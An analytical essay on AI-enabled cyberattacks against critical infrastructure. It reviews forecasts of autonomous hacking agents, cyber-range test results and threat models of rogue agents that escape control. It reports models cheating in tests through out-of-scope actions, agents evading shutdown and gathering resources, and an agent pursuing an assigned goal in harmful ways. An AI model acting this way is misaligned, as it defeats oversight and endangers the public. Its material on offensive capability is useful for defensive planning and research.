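An increase in speed becomes a discontinuity when the attack outpaces the response. Thapa and colleagues argue that what matters for infrastructure is how long an operator takes to contain an incident. After detecting it, someone has to confirm that the alarm is real, work out what it means, get approval to act, cut the connection and check that it worked. Suppose this takes a utility eight hours at night. An intruder who needs two weeks or even two days to reach the control network will probably be caught, but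 one who needs six hours will get there first. In Townsend's laboratory case, the models needed just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the control network. People who have to telephone each other can't respond that fast, however well they rehearse. The utility would need a different kind of defence, even though every step of the attack is familiar. It would have to let software cut connections without asking anyone, or separate the networks so thoroughly that an intruder in one can't reach the other.

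Defenders can also use AI to work faster, and if both sides gained equally, the balance between them would not change. Thapa and colleagues doubt that the gains will be equal. An attacker can try a new tool and lose little if it fails. But if a water utility's automated defences misidentify a maintenance engineer as an intruder, they may shut down the utility's own pumps, so it has to test and supervise such tools much more carefully.

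Falling costs produce a break when they make a new type of target worth attacking. Suppose that breaking into a small utility takes £40,000 of skilled labour and that the utility would pay a ransom of £25,000. Criminals will leave it alone, even if AI brings the cost down to £30,000. At £20,000 the attack becomes profitable, and so do attacks on other utilities of about the same size. Koch expects something similar for medium-sized companies that used to seem too small to justify a tailored attack. This also weakens the premise about goals, because criminals whose goals haven't changed can start attacking a whole class of operators they used to ignore.

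Who can attack depends on skill and coordination. If AI replaces three specialists on a team of four, the remaining person no longer has to find, pay or trust the others. Koch thinks it more likely that capable groups will package AI tools and sell them to less capable attackers than that every petty criminal will become an elite hacker. The number of attackers could then rise quickly once somebody offers a package that works on industrial systems.

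The conclusion that familiar defences will go on working mostly holds for preventive measures. Ordinary good passwords stopped the attempt in Monterrey. Automated tools can also be easy to spot, since Google found that those it studied gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. But the US agencies, quoted by SecurityWeek, warned that AI also helps attackers to "adapt to defensive measures", and Dragos expects industrial operators that rely on prevention alone to become less safe as models improve. The conclusion is weakest for defences that depend on a person having time to think.

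### Threats that nobody has recorded yet

Much of the evidence for the premises comes from attacks that investigators have already examined. Anyone who relies on it will recognise a new threat late, because someone has to detect an attack and analysts have to investigate it before they can publish. This happened fairly quickly in the Monterrey case, where the wider campaign against Mexican government bodies began in December 2025 and the security firm Gambit published its findings in April 2026.

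Discovery can take much longer. Help Net Security also describes fast16, sabotage software that quietly corrupts engineering simulations, including calculations needed to design nuclear weapons. Its core components date from 2005, but researchers only uncovered it about twenty years later. Anyone who judged attackers' abilities from the cases known in 2006 would have missed one of the most sophisticated tools in existence. Recorded cases are also biased toward clumsy, noisy attackers, who get caught more often than careful ones.

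AI adds to the problem because victims may not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote an attack script. Investigators know what Claude did in Monterrey because they recovered the intruder's own material, and Google's researchers learned about exploit_agent from a server that its operator had left exposed. On 17 August 2026, CBINEWS wrote that there was no evidence of AI use in the American water attacks. Two days later, US agencies warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). Sabin says this type of controller played a key role in the water attacks. The warning doesn't prove that the water attackers used AI, but it shows that a report of no evidence can quickly become outdated.

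The criticism that assessments come late applies better to statements about the present than to forecasts. Dragos, for example, judged that autonomous AI attacks on infrastructure were "not currently observed", which a utility manager can easily read as a statement about next year. The criticism is unfair to the NCSC's formal forecasts and to its December 2026 post, which responded to a test result.

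Assessors reasonably reply that money a utility spends on an attack nobody has seen can't go toward fixing the weaknesses that attackers use every day. The small American water systems with factory-set passwords needed new passwords and controllers taken off the internet, not a plan for autonomous agents. Inglis spoke of forty or fifty years of neglected maintenance, and a few dramatic warnings about AI won't raise the money for that. Dragos thinks public discussion has sometimes amplified "fear and hype" about autonomous attacks.

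There are signs that new threats draw attention away from old ones. Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* (2026) observed that critical infrastructure and operational technology got far less attention than AI at Black Hat, one of the industry's main conferences. It added that agents act through existing systems, so if those stay insecure, an agent won't have to get far to do damage. Even someone who expects autonomous attackers therefore has a reason to fix old weaknesses first.

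The reply is strongest where a utility can put the missing defence in place quickly. It can change a password in a minute, so it loses little by preparing only for current attackers until new ones appear. But it can't rebuild a control network in a month, or train staff to run the plant by hand after an attack has begun. If it waits for investigators to document a threat before starting measures that take years, the protection will arrive years after the first victims needed it.

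## Why some researchers plan for autonomous attackers

Some researchers work out what an attacker that doesn't exist yet could do, rather than waiting for recorded attacks. The most detailed attempt is *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues. They call this attacker a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA.

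Their report and two other papers from 2026 give four separate reasons to expect a break in the threat:

- attackers would no longer need skilled people for every operation they run at once;
- they could afford to tailor an attack to each victim;
- weaker groups would get skills that only the best have today; and
- an agent might attack without any human directing it.

A planner can accept any of these and reject the rest. Only the last requires the AI to do something its operator didn't want.

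### What a HACCA would have to do

A HACCA, as Ee and colleagues define it, starts and sustains a campaign against a well-defended network, over weeks or months, without human supervision. They take their minimum standard from a scale by the research organisation RAND, which ranks hacking operations by the people and money behind them. At the bottom is one amateur with up to $1,000 and a few days to spend. At the top are the most capable states, which can put 1,000 people and $1 billion into a single operation. A HACCA has to match at least the middle of the scale, which means about ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. Large ransomware gangs operate at this level, and the authors' example of the harm they can do is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. (Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article that presents the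 report, sets the bar higher, at roughly tens of hackers and at least a million dollars.)

The agent needs offensive abilities to carry an attack through many stages and keep its access to the network, and operational abilities to keep itself running. The paper divides the operational work into five tactics: maintaining the computers and software the agent runs on, coordinating its copies, acquiring money and computing power, avoiding detection and shutdown, and adapting when defences change. An attacker who directs the agent can do some of this work, but anything he does himself may help investigators trace him, which gives him a reason to leave more to the agent.

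This is a high bar. The criminal system exploit_agent falls well below it because it made only short attacks on websites. An agent that could only shut down badly protected waterworks would also fall short. The first HACCA would matter a great deal to an intelligence agency or a national grid operator, but less capable agents could cause trouble for a small utility long before then.

### The forecast of 2028 to 2030

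Ee and colleagues estimate that HACCAs could become technically feasible between 2028 and 2030. They extrapolate from the length of task that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Researchers usually use the longest task that an agent completes half of the time. Ee and colleagues assume that a HACCA needs to manage tasks of about one working month, or 192 hours, and count how many more times the task length must double to reach that level. Their figures come from METR, a research group that tests AI models, and from the UK's AI Security Institute.

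| Type of task | Starting length | Doubling time | Doublings to reach 192 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, standing in for operational abilities | 6 hours 34 minutes (December 2025) | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| Hacking, standing in for offensive abilities | 1 hour 20 minutes (mid-2025) | 8 months | 7.2 | Spring 2030 |

The paper presents this as a rough illustration. The assumed 50% success rate is a weak point, because an intruder who fails half the time won't last for months inside a well-defended network. At an 80% success rate, the model behind the software figure can manage tasks of only 55 minutes. Starting from there adds nearly three doublings, or about 20 months. Raising the required task length from one month to six adds slightly less. Because the trend is exponential, even a large mistake about what a HACCA needs moves the date by only a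 year or two, as long as the trend holds.

The forecast may not hold for every ability. The tests leave out some things a HACCA would need, such as keeping an operation secret for months while people look for it, and the authors point out that a HACCA is feasible only once its slowest-improving ability is good enough. Both starting points also predate Mythos and Astra, so anyone who uses the forecast now should redo it with newer measurements. Even when a HACCA is feasible, somebody has to get hold of a suitable model, pay to run it and want to use it before one is deployed.

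### Ten stages in a row

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large review of AI risks published in February 2026, was closer to the multiplier framing. It concluded that AI had so far mainly accelerated or scaled existing attack methods. It also stated that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. According to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review*, this was because models in long attacks issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors without human help.

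These findings cover the record up to early 2026, and some are out of date now that Google has announced, in November, that autonomous attacks have arrived. The reviewers also acknowledged that incident reports rarely establish whether AI caused a trend, and that tests can miss what a model is able to do. In some cases, outsiders reportedly connected a model to better software and got more hacking ability out of it than its developer's tests had found before release.

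Their explanation is more useful for forecasting than the record, because small gains in reliability greatly improve the odds of completing a long sequence of steps. Suppose an attack on a water utility has ten stages, and the agent must succeed at all of them. If it succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability p¹⁰, which is about 11% when p is 80%, 60% when p is 95%, and 90% when p is 99%. Tests of single stages would show a rise from 80% to 95%, an increase of less than a fifth, while successful attacks became more than five times as common. Harm can also jump in this way while models improve only gradually.

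One unreliable stage can make a whole attack unreliable. An agent that is 99% reliable at nine stages and 30% reliable at the tenth completes the attack about 27% of the time. If a skilled person handles the tenth stage and always succeeds, the figure rises to 91%. Attackers therefore have good reason to use nearly autonomous agents before fully autonomous ones are worth using.

In real attacks, the outcome of one stage affects the chance of success at later stages. The table shows how the chance of completing all ten stages changes under other assumptions.

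| Assumption | 80% per stage | 95% per stage | 99% per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try at each stage | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| A second, independent try after a failure | 66% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Unlimited tries, but half of first failures are dead ends | 35% | 78% | 95% |
| Unlimited tries, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attack | 31% | 77% | 95% |

Retries help the attacker greatly if each has an independent chance of success. Often, though, a retry fails for the same reason as the first attempt, because the agent lacks some piece of knowledge or the utility has no weakness at that point. If retrying can't fix half of the first failures, an agent that is 80% reliable at each step completes the attack only 35% of the time, however often it retries.

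Correlation can also help the attacker. The 80% could be an average across two equal-sized groups of utilities, with the agent getting through each stage 98% of the time at neglected utilities and 62% at well-run ones. It would then complete about 82% of its attacks on the neglected utilities and less than 1% of those on the others. Its overall success rate would be 41%, nearly four times what it would be with a uniform 80%. An agent's mediocre average is therefore little reassurance to a country if the neglected utilities supply a lot of people.

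Active defenders limit an agent's chances to fail and try again. The last row of the table assumes that half of all failures alert a defender, who then removes the agent. An agent with unlimited independent tries would otherwise always succeed eventually, but under this assumption the 80% agent succeeds less than a third of the time. The defender helps much less against a 99% agent, because it seldom makes the mistakes that raise an alert. Monitoring that relies on intruders' mistakes will probably become less useful as agents improve, unless it can also recognise an intrusion that is going well.

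### More operations than people

Much of Ee and colleagues' strategic argument is about labour. Agents would make attacks cheaper for states, which already spy on each other constantly and occasionally commit sabotage. As costs fell, criminals and less capable states would get agents too. The damage would depend on whether defenders kept up. Ee and colleagues worry most about regional utilities and hospitals, which often struggle to follow even current good security practice.

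The main example given of a labour shortage is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, whose analysis Just Security describes, within weeks Russian hackers had used up their initial technical resources and turned to cruder, more opportunistic methods. An attacker could set copies of an AI agent to work on a whole sector, such as energy, without supervising each one.

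The war in Ukraine is good evidence that skilled labour runs out, but weaker evidence that this shortage limited the damage. Ukraine and its allies defended well, the Russian army coordinated poorly with its hackers, and conventional weapons did far more harm than malware. More hackers might therefore have made little difference.

Ee and colleagues think agents would be well suited to interrupting service at many plants, but much less able to destroy equipment. Many plants have mechanical safeguards, such as pressure relief valves, that no software can override. Recovery could still be slow, because engineers often have to reprogram industrial controllers individually, whereas IT staff can restore many office computers at once from backups. Defenders would therefore still be limited by a shortage of skilled people, even if agents solved that problem for attackers. A country with only enough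 specialists to restore two waterworks at a time could have others out of service for weeks.

Computing power would be a new limit on attackers. The authors expect an early HACCA might need tens or hundreds of the most advanced AI chips. This limit should ease faster than a shortage of skilled hackers, because the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of two or three a year, whereas a good hacker takes years to train.

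One objection is that being able to do more damage doesn't give a government a reason to attack. Several states can already do serious harm to each other's infrastructure and mostly refrain, because they fear retaliation and would gain little from attacking. This is a good argument against expecting constant sabotage in peacetime, but it is less reassuring in a crisis, when intentions can change within days. Ee and colleagues note that states now need months to prepare a serious attack, and that HACCAs might let them launch one on demand.

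States may also prefer to keep people in charge. The authors accept that the US and China might decide against fully autonomous agents because early ones would be unreliable, or because rivals would catch up within months. Separate AI tools under human direction might serve them better. These tools could still let the same staff run many more campaigns. If a campaign that takes ten people today needed only one officer to spend an hour a day approving the important steps, that officer could run eight campaigns in an eight-hour day, doing work that now takes eighty people. Most of the increase in scale could therefore come without HACCAs.

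### Tailoring attacks to each victim

Criminals have usually had to choose between studying a few valuable targets closely and sending the same crude attack to thousands. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders came to rely on this. Working out how to attack a program takes about as much work whether ten organisations use it or ten million, so attackers concentrated on popular software. A small utility with an obscure billing system had some protection because it wasn't worth an attacker's time to study.

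These researchers expect agents to remove much of that protection by greatly reducing the labor the study requires. Agents could also tailor an attack to the victim after breaking in. Ransomware attackers treat most victims alike, partly because researching each one would take too much labor. An agent could read a victim's documents, work out which information or service mattered most to the victim, and adjust the ransom demand accordingly.

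Sceptics reply that agents are noisy and unreliable, and that attackers need stealth and discipline. Zhuo and colleagues answer that if attempts are cheap enough, an attacker can profit even when most of them fail. Say a successful attack brings in £25,000. If the attacker pays specialists £20,000 for each attempt, he has to succeed 80% of the time to break even. If an agent makes each attempt for £200, he has to succeed only 0.8% of the time, so he profits even if the agent fails 98 times in 100. Zhuo and colleagues add that early phishing kits and other ready-made attack tools were also unreliable but spread anyway.

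That answer works for a criminal who doesn't care which utility pays, but much less well for a state that wants to disable one particular control centre on a given night. The state's first failure may alert the operator, and it may then lose access that took months to gain. Ee and colleagues describe how attackers using malware called TRITON got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. While trying to cause an explosion, the attackers accidentally shut the plant down twice, which led to their discovery. Zhuo and colleagues limit their argument to financially motivated attackers without a state's resources, so it supports planning for many more attacks on small operators but has little bearing on sabotage of the best-defended ones.

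They also doubt that AI developers can prevent this by training models to refuse harmful requests, since attackers can remove such training from any model they run themselves. They propose instead that defenders build hacking agents first, confine them to closely monitored practice networks, record how each attack works, and use the records to train other agents that only find and repair flaws. A hacking agent could leak or escape, so the authors would restrict access more tightly as its measured ability rose. Even so, defenders would be creating the kind of agent the authors fear, on the grounds that attackers will create it anyway. That argument is persuasive if attackers are close behind, but much less so if they are years behind.

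### Top-tier skill for weaker groups

A middling criminal gang might one day have network skills that are now the preserve of the elite hacking unit at the US National Security Agency, according to Just Security. Ee and colleagues illustrate how that could happen with a timeline, which they don't offer as a prediction:

- At first a HACCA costs tens of millions of dollars, and only the US and China can build one.
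- One to three years later, states such as Russia, Iran and North Korea can run them, and perhaps organised criminals.
- Three to seven years after the first one, a technically skilled individual can run a basic version for a few thousand dollars.

The model itself could spread much faster than this. The authors estimate that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually trail the best models overall by about three months. Their timeline is slower because running a HACCA would stay expensive after the model became available. Once attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer can't see what they do with it or cut them off, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also stresses.

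The argument from intent weakens as dangerous capabilities spread. Fear of retaliation can keep a capability unused if only five governments have it and all five are deterred, but once 500 groups have it, every one of them has to be restrained. A group can also cause a public emergency without wanting to. The gang that attacked Colonial Pipeline wanted a ransom, and the company shut the pipeline down itself after the gang got into its office computers.

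Defenders will have agents too, which is probably the best reason to doubt that giving weak attackers elite skills would be a disaster. An agent that can find flaws to exploit can also find them for the software's maker to fix. The International AI Safety Report left open which side would gain more, and said the answer would depend partly on policy, including who gets access to the best models. Ee and colleagues suggest that AI might favour defenders in the long run, but expect attackers to gain first, particularly against organisations that are already behind.

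How much defensive agents help a small utility depends partly on who runs them. If the maker of its remote-access gateway uses them to remove flaws before selling the product, the utility is safer without doing anything. If the utility has to run the agents itself, it needs people to supervise them and act on what they find. The output can overwhelm even capable engineers. Just Security recounts that the maintainers of cURL, a widely used open-source tool, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of poor AI-generated reports. A defensive agent also needs extensive access to the network it protects, which makes it a valuable target for an intruder. And better software from the maker won't help an old controller that no longer gets updates.

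### Agents that nobody directs

All the attackers so far have been people with better tools. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a paper on how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, describes a rogue agent as "a fundamentally novel category of threat actor". Analysts who profile attackers assume that they have human motives, work at human speed and tire as people do, none of which would hold for a rogue agent. It would have no ideology or criminal associates to trace, although investigators could at first trace it to the company that trained it and the organisation that deployed it.

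These researchers warn that their own vocabulary can mislead. Saying that an agent "pursues goals" or "evades detection" may suggest human intentions that it doesn't have. They describe agents in the terms used for threat actors because investigators already know those terms, and they make no claim about what goes on inside the machine. The problem for a utility is that the software keeps taking harmful actions that nobody ordered and nobody can easily stop.

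Bollinger and colleagues consider two situations. In the first, an agent escapes from its developer and gathers computing power and money. They judged in June 2026 that this would take abilities that existing systems had not fully demonstrated. In the second, an organisation deliberately gives an agent access to something important, such as the management of an energy grid, and the agent pursues its assigned target in ways nobody intended. This needs no new abilities, and they consider it the more urgent problem.

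The danger from an AI agent could look mundane at a water utility. Managers tell the agent to cut the electricity bill, and it lets the reservoirs run low to avoid pumping at expensive hours. Its explanations are sensible and the savings are real, so the staff gradually stop checking. Then a large fire breaks out and there isn't enough water. Strong passwords and extra layers of defence would not have helped, because the agent already had authorised access. The word "attacker" also seems to fit this agent poorly. Engineers have long dealt with automatic systems that follow a badly chosen target, and some of their remedies would work here, such as a minimum water level that the agent cannot change.

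The escaped agent fits the description better. Ee and colleagues suggest three ways in which a state or gang could lose control of a HACCA: its goals could diverge from its operator's, an adversary could subvert it, or several agents could interact in unforeseen ways. To remain a threat, an escaped HACCA would have to pay for its own computing, keep the same goals as it changed, and withstand its developer's attempts to shut it down. Ee and colleagues don't expect early HACCAs to manage this, and they think the authorities might keep a population of later ones in check, much as police contain cybercrime without ending it.

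Fear of retaliation restrains governments but might not restrain an agent with a badly specified goal. Even so, the agent would need a reason to attack. One that was only gathering computing power would have no obvious reason to attack a waterworks, and some reason to keep the electricity on. The more worrying case is an agent that a military had built to disrupt an enemy's infrastructure and that carried on after its operators lost control. Ee and colleagues regard such outcomes as unlikely but potentially catastrophic. They say the same of an autonomous operation that strays into systems connected with nuclear weapons during a crisis, when a government might mistake it for the start of an attack and have only minutes to decide how to respond.

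Both papers predate the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models in the summer of 2026, which *AISN #79* also describes (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Those incidents make the first step harder to dismiss, but an agent that gets out still has to support itself and avoid being switched off.

A utility would defend itself against an escaped agent much as it would against a human intruder, by fixing flaws, separating its networks and watching for odd behaviour. A government would have to change its response more, because it could not arrest the agent, sanction it or threaten to retaliate. It would have to find the computers running the agent, possibly in several countries, and persuade whoever controlled them to turn them off.

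## What controlled tests of AI agents show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder. The hardest are cyber ranges, practice networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. According to AISI, experts build each range from simulated machines, services and flaws, arranged into a chain of steps that begins once the attacker has reached the network. The model must work out the steps itself and recover when something fails.

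Capture-the-flag challenges are a simpler test, in which a model solves one self-contained hacking puzzle to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They test whether a model has a particular skill. A range also tests whether it can follow a plan for hours, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified as the weak point of AI agents.

Testers can score a model on a cyber range by the average number of steps it completes or by how often it completes the whole attack. The average can rise gradually for a year while the number of complete attacks stays at zero and then increases sharply. Much of the disagreement about whether AI's hacking ability has jumped arises because people look at different scores.

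### The Last Ones

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. Its builders left a route through the network for models to find. AISI's estimate of the time a human expert would need is about 14 hours according to LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, and roughly 20 according to The Decoder.

AISI tested seven leading models released before March 2026. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 15.6 of the 32 steps on average, at about £65 an attempt. That was six times as far as models had got 18 months earlier, but no publicly released model had yet finished the range.

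In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step hacking test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that this showed the gains were not limited to one family of models. Sources disagree on GPT-5.5's score. gentic.news reports 2 successes in 10 attempts, while Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports 3. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10 attempts. When AISI compared models again in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

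In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when performance was already improving fast. AI Impacts' method gives a rough size for this step. The number of completed steps had risen sixfold in 18 months, doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the best models would have averaged all 32 steps in about September 2026. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in April, but only in some attempts, so it was at most about five months ahead of the trend. A straight line through the same two figures would put it up to 21 months ahead. A trend based on two points is unreliable, but neither estimate is close to the several years' worth of progress that would count as a break in capability.

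The number of complete attacks looks much more like a threshold. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models went from never finishing The Last Ones to finishing it two or three times in ten. According to gentic.news, their score on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges rose from 52.4% to 71.4% over the same interval, a large but not startling gain.

Opus 4.6's average of 15.6 steps also suggests that some steps were much harder than others. If the model had been equally reliable at every step and had stopped at its first failure, that average would mean it got through each step about 95% of the time and finished the whole range in about one attempt in five. No model had finished at that point, so a few difficult steps were probably blocking them all. A model that learns to get past such steps can go from never finishing to finishing often without improving much at anything else.

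Small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better, because ten attempts are very few. The two versions of Mythos Preview together finished nine of twenty attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes more than a third of the time.

These results are relevant only to the claim that AI capability advances in jumps. The test network was weakly defended and had an attack route deliberately built into it, so the results can't show whether real operators would suffer more harm. The tests also didn't require the models to invent a new kind of attack.

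### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The range simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed its design. The designers used threat modelling, working out how an attacker might get through and adding defences accordingly. Designing, building and securing the network took five months.

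Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route, so a model could succeed only by finding an unintended route that the design review had not eliminated. AISI tested three OpenAI models, which worked without human help.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | None succeeded | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
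| Median cost in model use | None succeeded | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the one reported in headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and does not show how long human attackers would have needed.

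GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but this doesn't prove that it would always succeed, even on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. The result does rule out the kind of unreliability that AI agents showed at the start of the year, when the best of them got halfway through an easier range.

The improvement between the two Astra models was mostly in speed. Both had a median cost of roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. The dollar figures cover only model use. A real attacker would also have to obtain the model, set up the software around it and choose a target.

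AISI seems to have been most struck by how the models succeeded, which it described as "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones didn't work. AISI had not seen models work this way in its ranges before.

A misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. Zero Energy was therefore a test of assumed compromise, and it doesn't show whether the models could have broken in from outside. This matters less for the water utility than for a company with a well-guarded perimeter, because many of the attackers described so far got in through weak passwords or exposed equipment, which doesn't take an advanced model. The next version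 of the range will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start with a foothold.

#### A threshold or a slope?

In one generation, OpenAI's models went from completing no attacks to completing nearly all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although it had performed best of the models tested on The Last Ones. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

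However, a limit on time or money can make gradual progress look like a threshold. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-5.6 Sol were slower than GPT-6 Astra by the same factor, it would need about 118 hours, or five days. Under a shorter limit that still gave GPT-6 Astra enough time, GPT-5.6 Sol would score zero and GPT-6 Astra would score 100%, even though speed had improved at a steady rate from model to model.

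Nobody ran earlier models on Zero Energy, either, and AISI can't say precisely how much harder it is than The Last Ones. The results therefore can't show a departure from an earlier trend on an unchanged test, which is what a jump in capability would require. The NCSC called the result a "major step change", but *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a joint text by the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had already used almost the same phrase in June about Mythos and GPT-5.5. Two step changes in half a year look rather like fast, steady progress. AISI says it has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign of a slowdown.

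A separate evaluation found a similar gap between the same generations of model. The security lab Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were also much cheaper, assuming both models cost the same per unit of text. These flaws were in real products rather than a network built for testing, so the improvement on Zero Energy is unlikely to be a quirk of that range.

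OpenAI's ratings show the same divide, with GPT-5.6 Sol at "High" and the Astra models at "Critical". This adds little to the argument for a jump, because any scale with named levels makes gradual change look like a series of steps.

#### New attacks and new attackers

AISI says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, in particular its condition about novel attack strategies. This is the strongest test evidence so far for the claim that AI brings a new kind of attack, but the attack was novel only in the sense that the models worked out a route the designers had not foreseen, as good human intruders also do. AISI's public summary gives planners little reason to think a utility would need a different defence to stop the models, but it does give them a reason to doubt that a design review alone will find every route.

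The models also came close to being a new kind of attacker, since they worked for many hours without direction. But people chose the target, set the models' goal and started each run from inside the network, so further tests would be needed to show whether an agent could do all of that itself.

### A network with nobody watching

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. None of the tests described so far therefore shows whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage on a live network.

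A faster agent would be more likely to finish an intrusion undetected, even if it were no stealthier than before. If the water utility's monitoring has a 5% chance of catching an intruder in any given hour, an agent that needs 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, finishes undetected about 11% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the chance rises to 45%, and at its best time, to 76%. The advantage disappears if the faster agent makes the same number of detectable mistakes in less time.

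Response time matters as much as detection. In an earlier example, the utility took eight hours to act on an alarm at night. If the agent's first action set off that alarm, the utility would stop a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run about seven hours before it finished, but the fastest run would finish before anyone acted. Tests on a range with no defenders can't establish which case is more realistic, but their timings show that the time available to respond is shrinking. The test results don't support a stronger claim about harm.

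*The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, a paper from the company Alias Robotics, reports that AI attackers' success rates fell to between 0% and 55% once an automated defender could close ports and change rules during the attack. The defender stopped every attack in several configurations, but results varied widely. Alias Robotics develops such software, so it has an interest in the result, and the test used a simulated network, where changing rules doesn't risk cutting off a real pump. Still, the result suggests that success rates measured on undefended test networks would be much lower against an active defender.

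Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This could bias the result either way, because a larger network takes longer to explore but has more ways in, including users who can be persuaded to open an attachment. The models had no internet access during the test, so they couldn't look anything up or download existing tools.

A model can also score well by cheating, which AISI defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach a goal. AISI found that every model in one set of its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol tried in about one test in eight. A shortcut that depends on a fault in the test would be useless at a waterworks, so testers who miss it will overstate the model's skill. But a model that is willing to break the rules of a task might also leave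 the network where its operator put it.

AISI regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A pass shows that a model can do at least what the test required, given the same instructions and supporting software. This is a sound way to interpret a model's skill, but not its performance in real attacks, where an agent faces obstacles that the range leaves out. DSIT and NCSC, whose officials rely on such tests, wrote in June that testing in synthetic environments gives only a "limited understanding" of how models perform outside them.

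### Tests on industrial systems

AISI also has a test range, Cooling Tower, that simulates an industrial control system like those that run a water utility's pumps. Yellow reports that no model had completed it until the newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

The result is again a threshold, in that complete attacks went from none to some, and it again rests on ten attempts. It bears on the claim about capability and weakens one of the assumptions behind the multiplier framing, that a lack of industrial knowledge will hold attackers back. According to gentic.news, AISI has warned that hacking ability is emerging from general improvements in AI. If industrial skill emerges the same way, a model could acquire it without anyone intending to train it for sabotage.

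The seven failed attempts are less reassuring than they look. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even an unsuccessful attack may disrupt essential operations. A test range would count such an attempt as a failure even if it would have stopped a real town's pumps.

Sabin's article describes a much larger set of tests, which the security company Frenos published in October 2026. Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to achieve a specific objective. The researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 required a complete attack plan. Each model was therefore tested on about 250 plans on average, a far better sample than ten attempts.

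| Models | Share of complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best performers | Roughly 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

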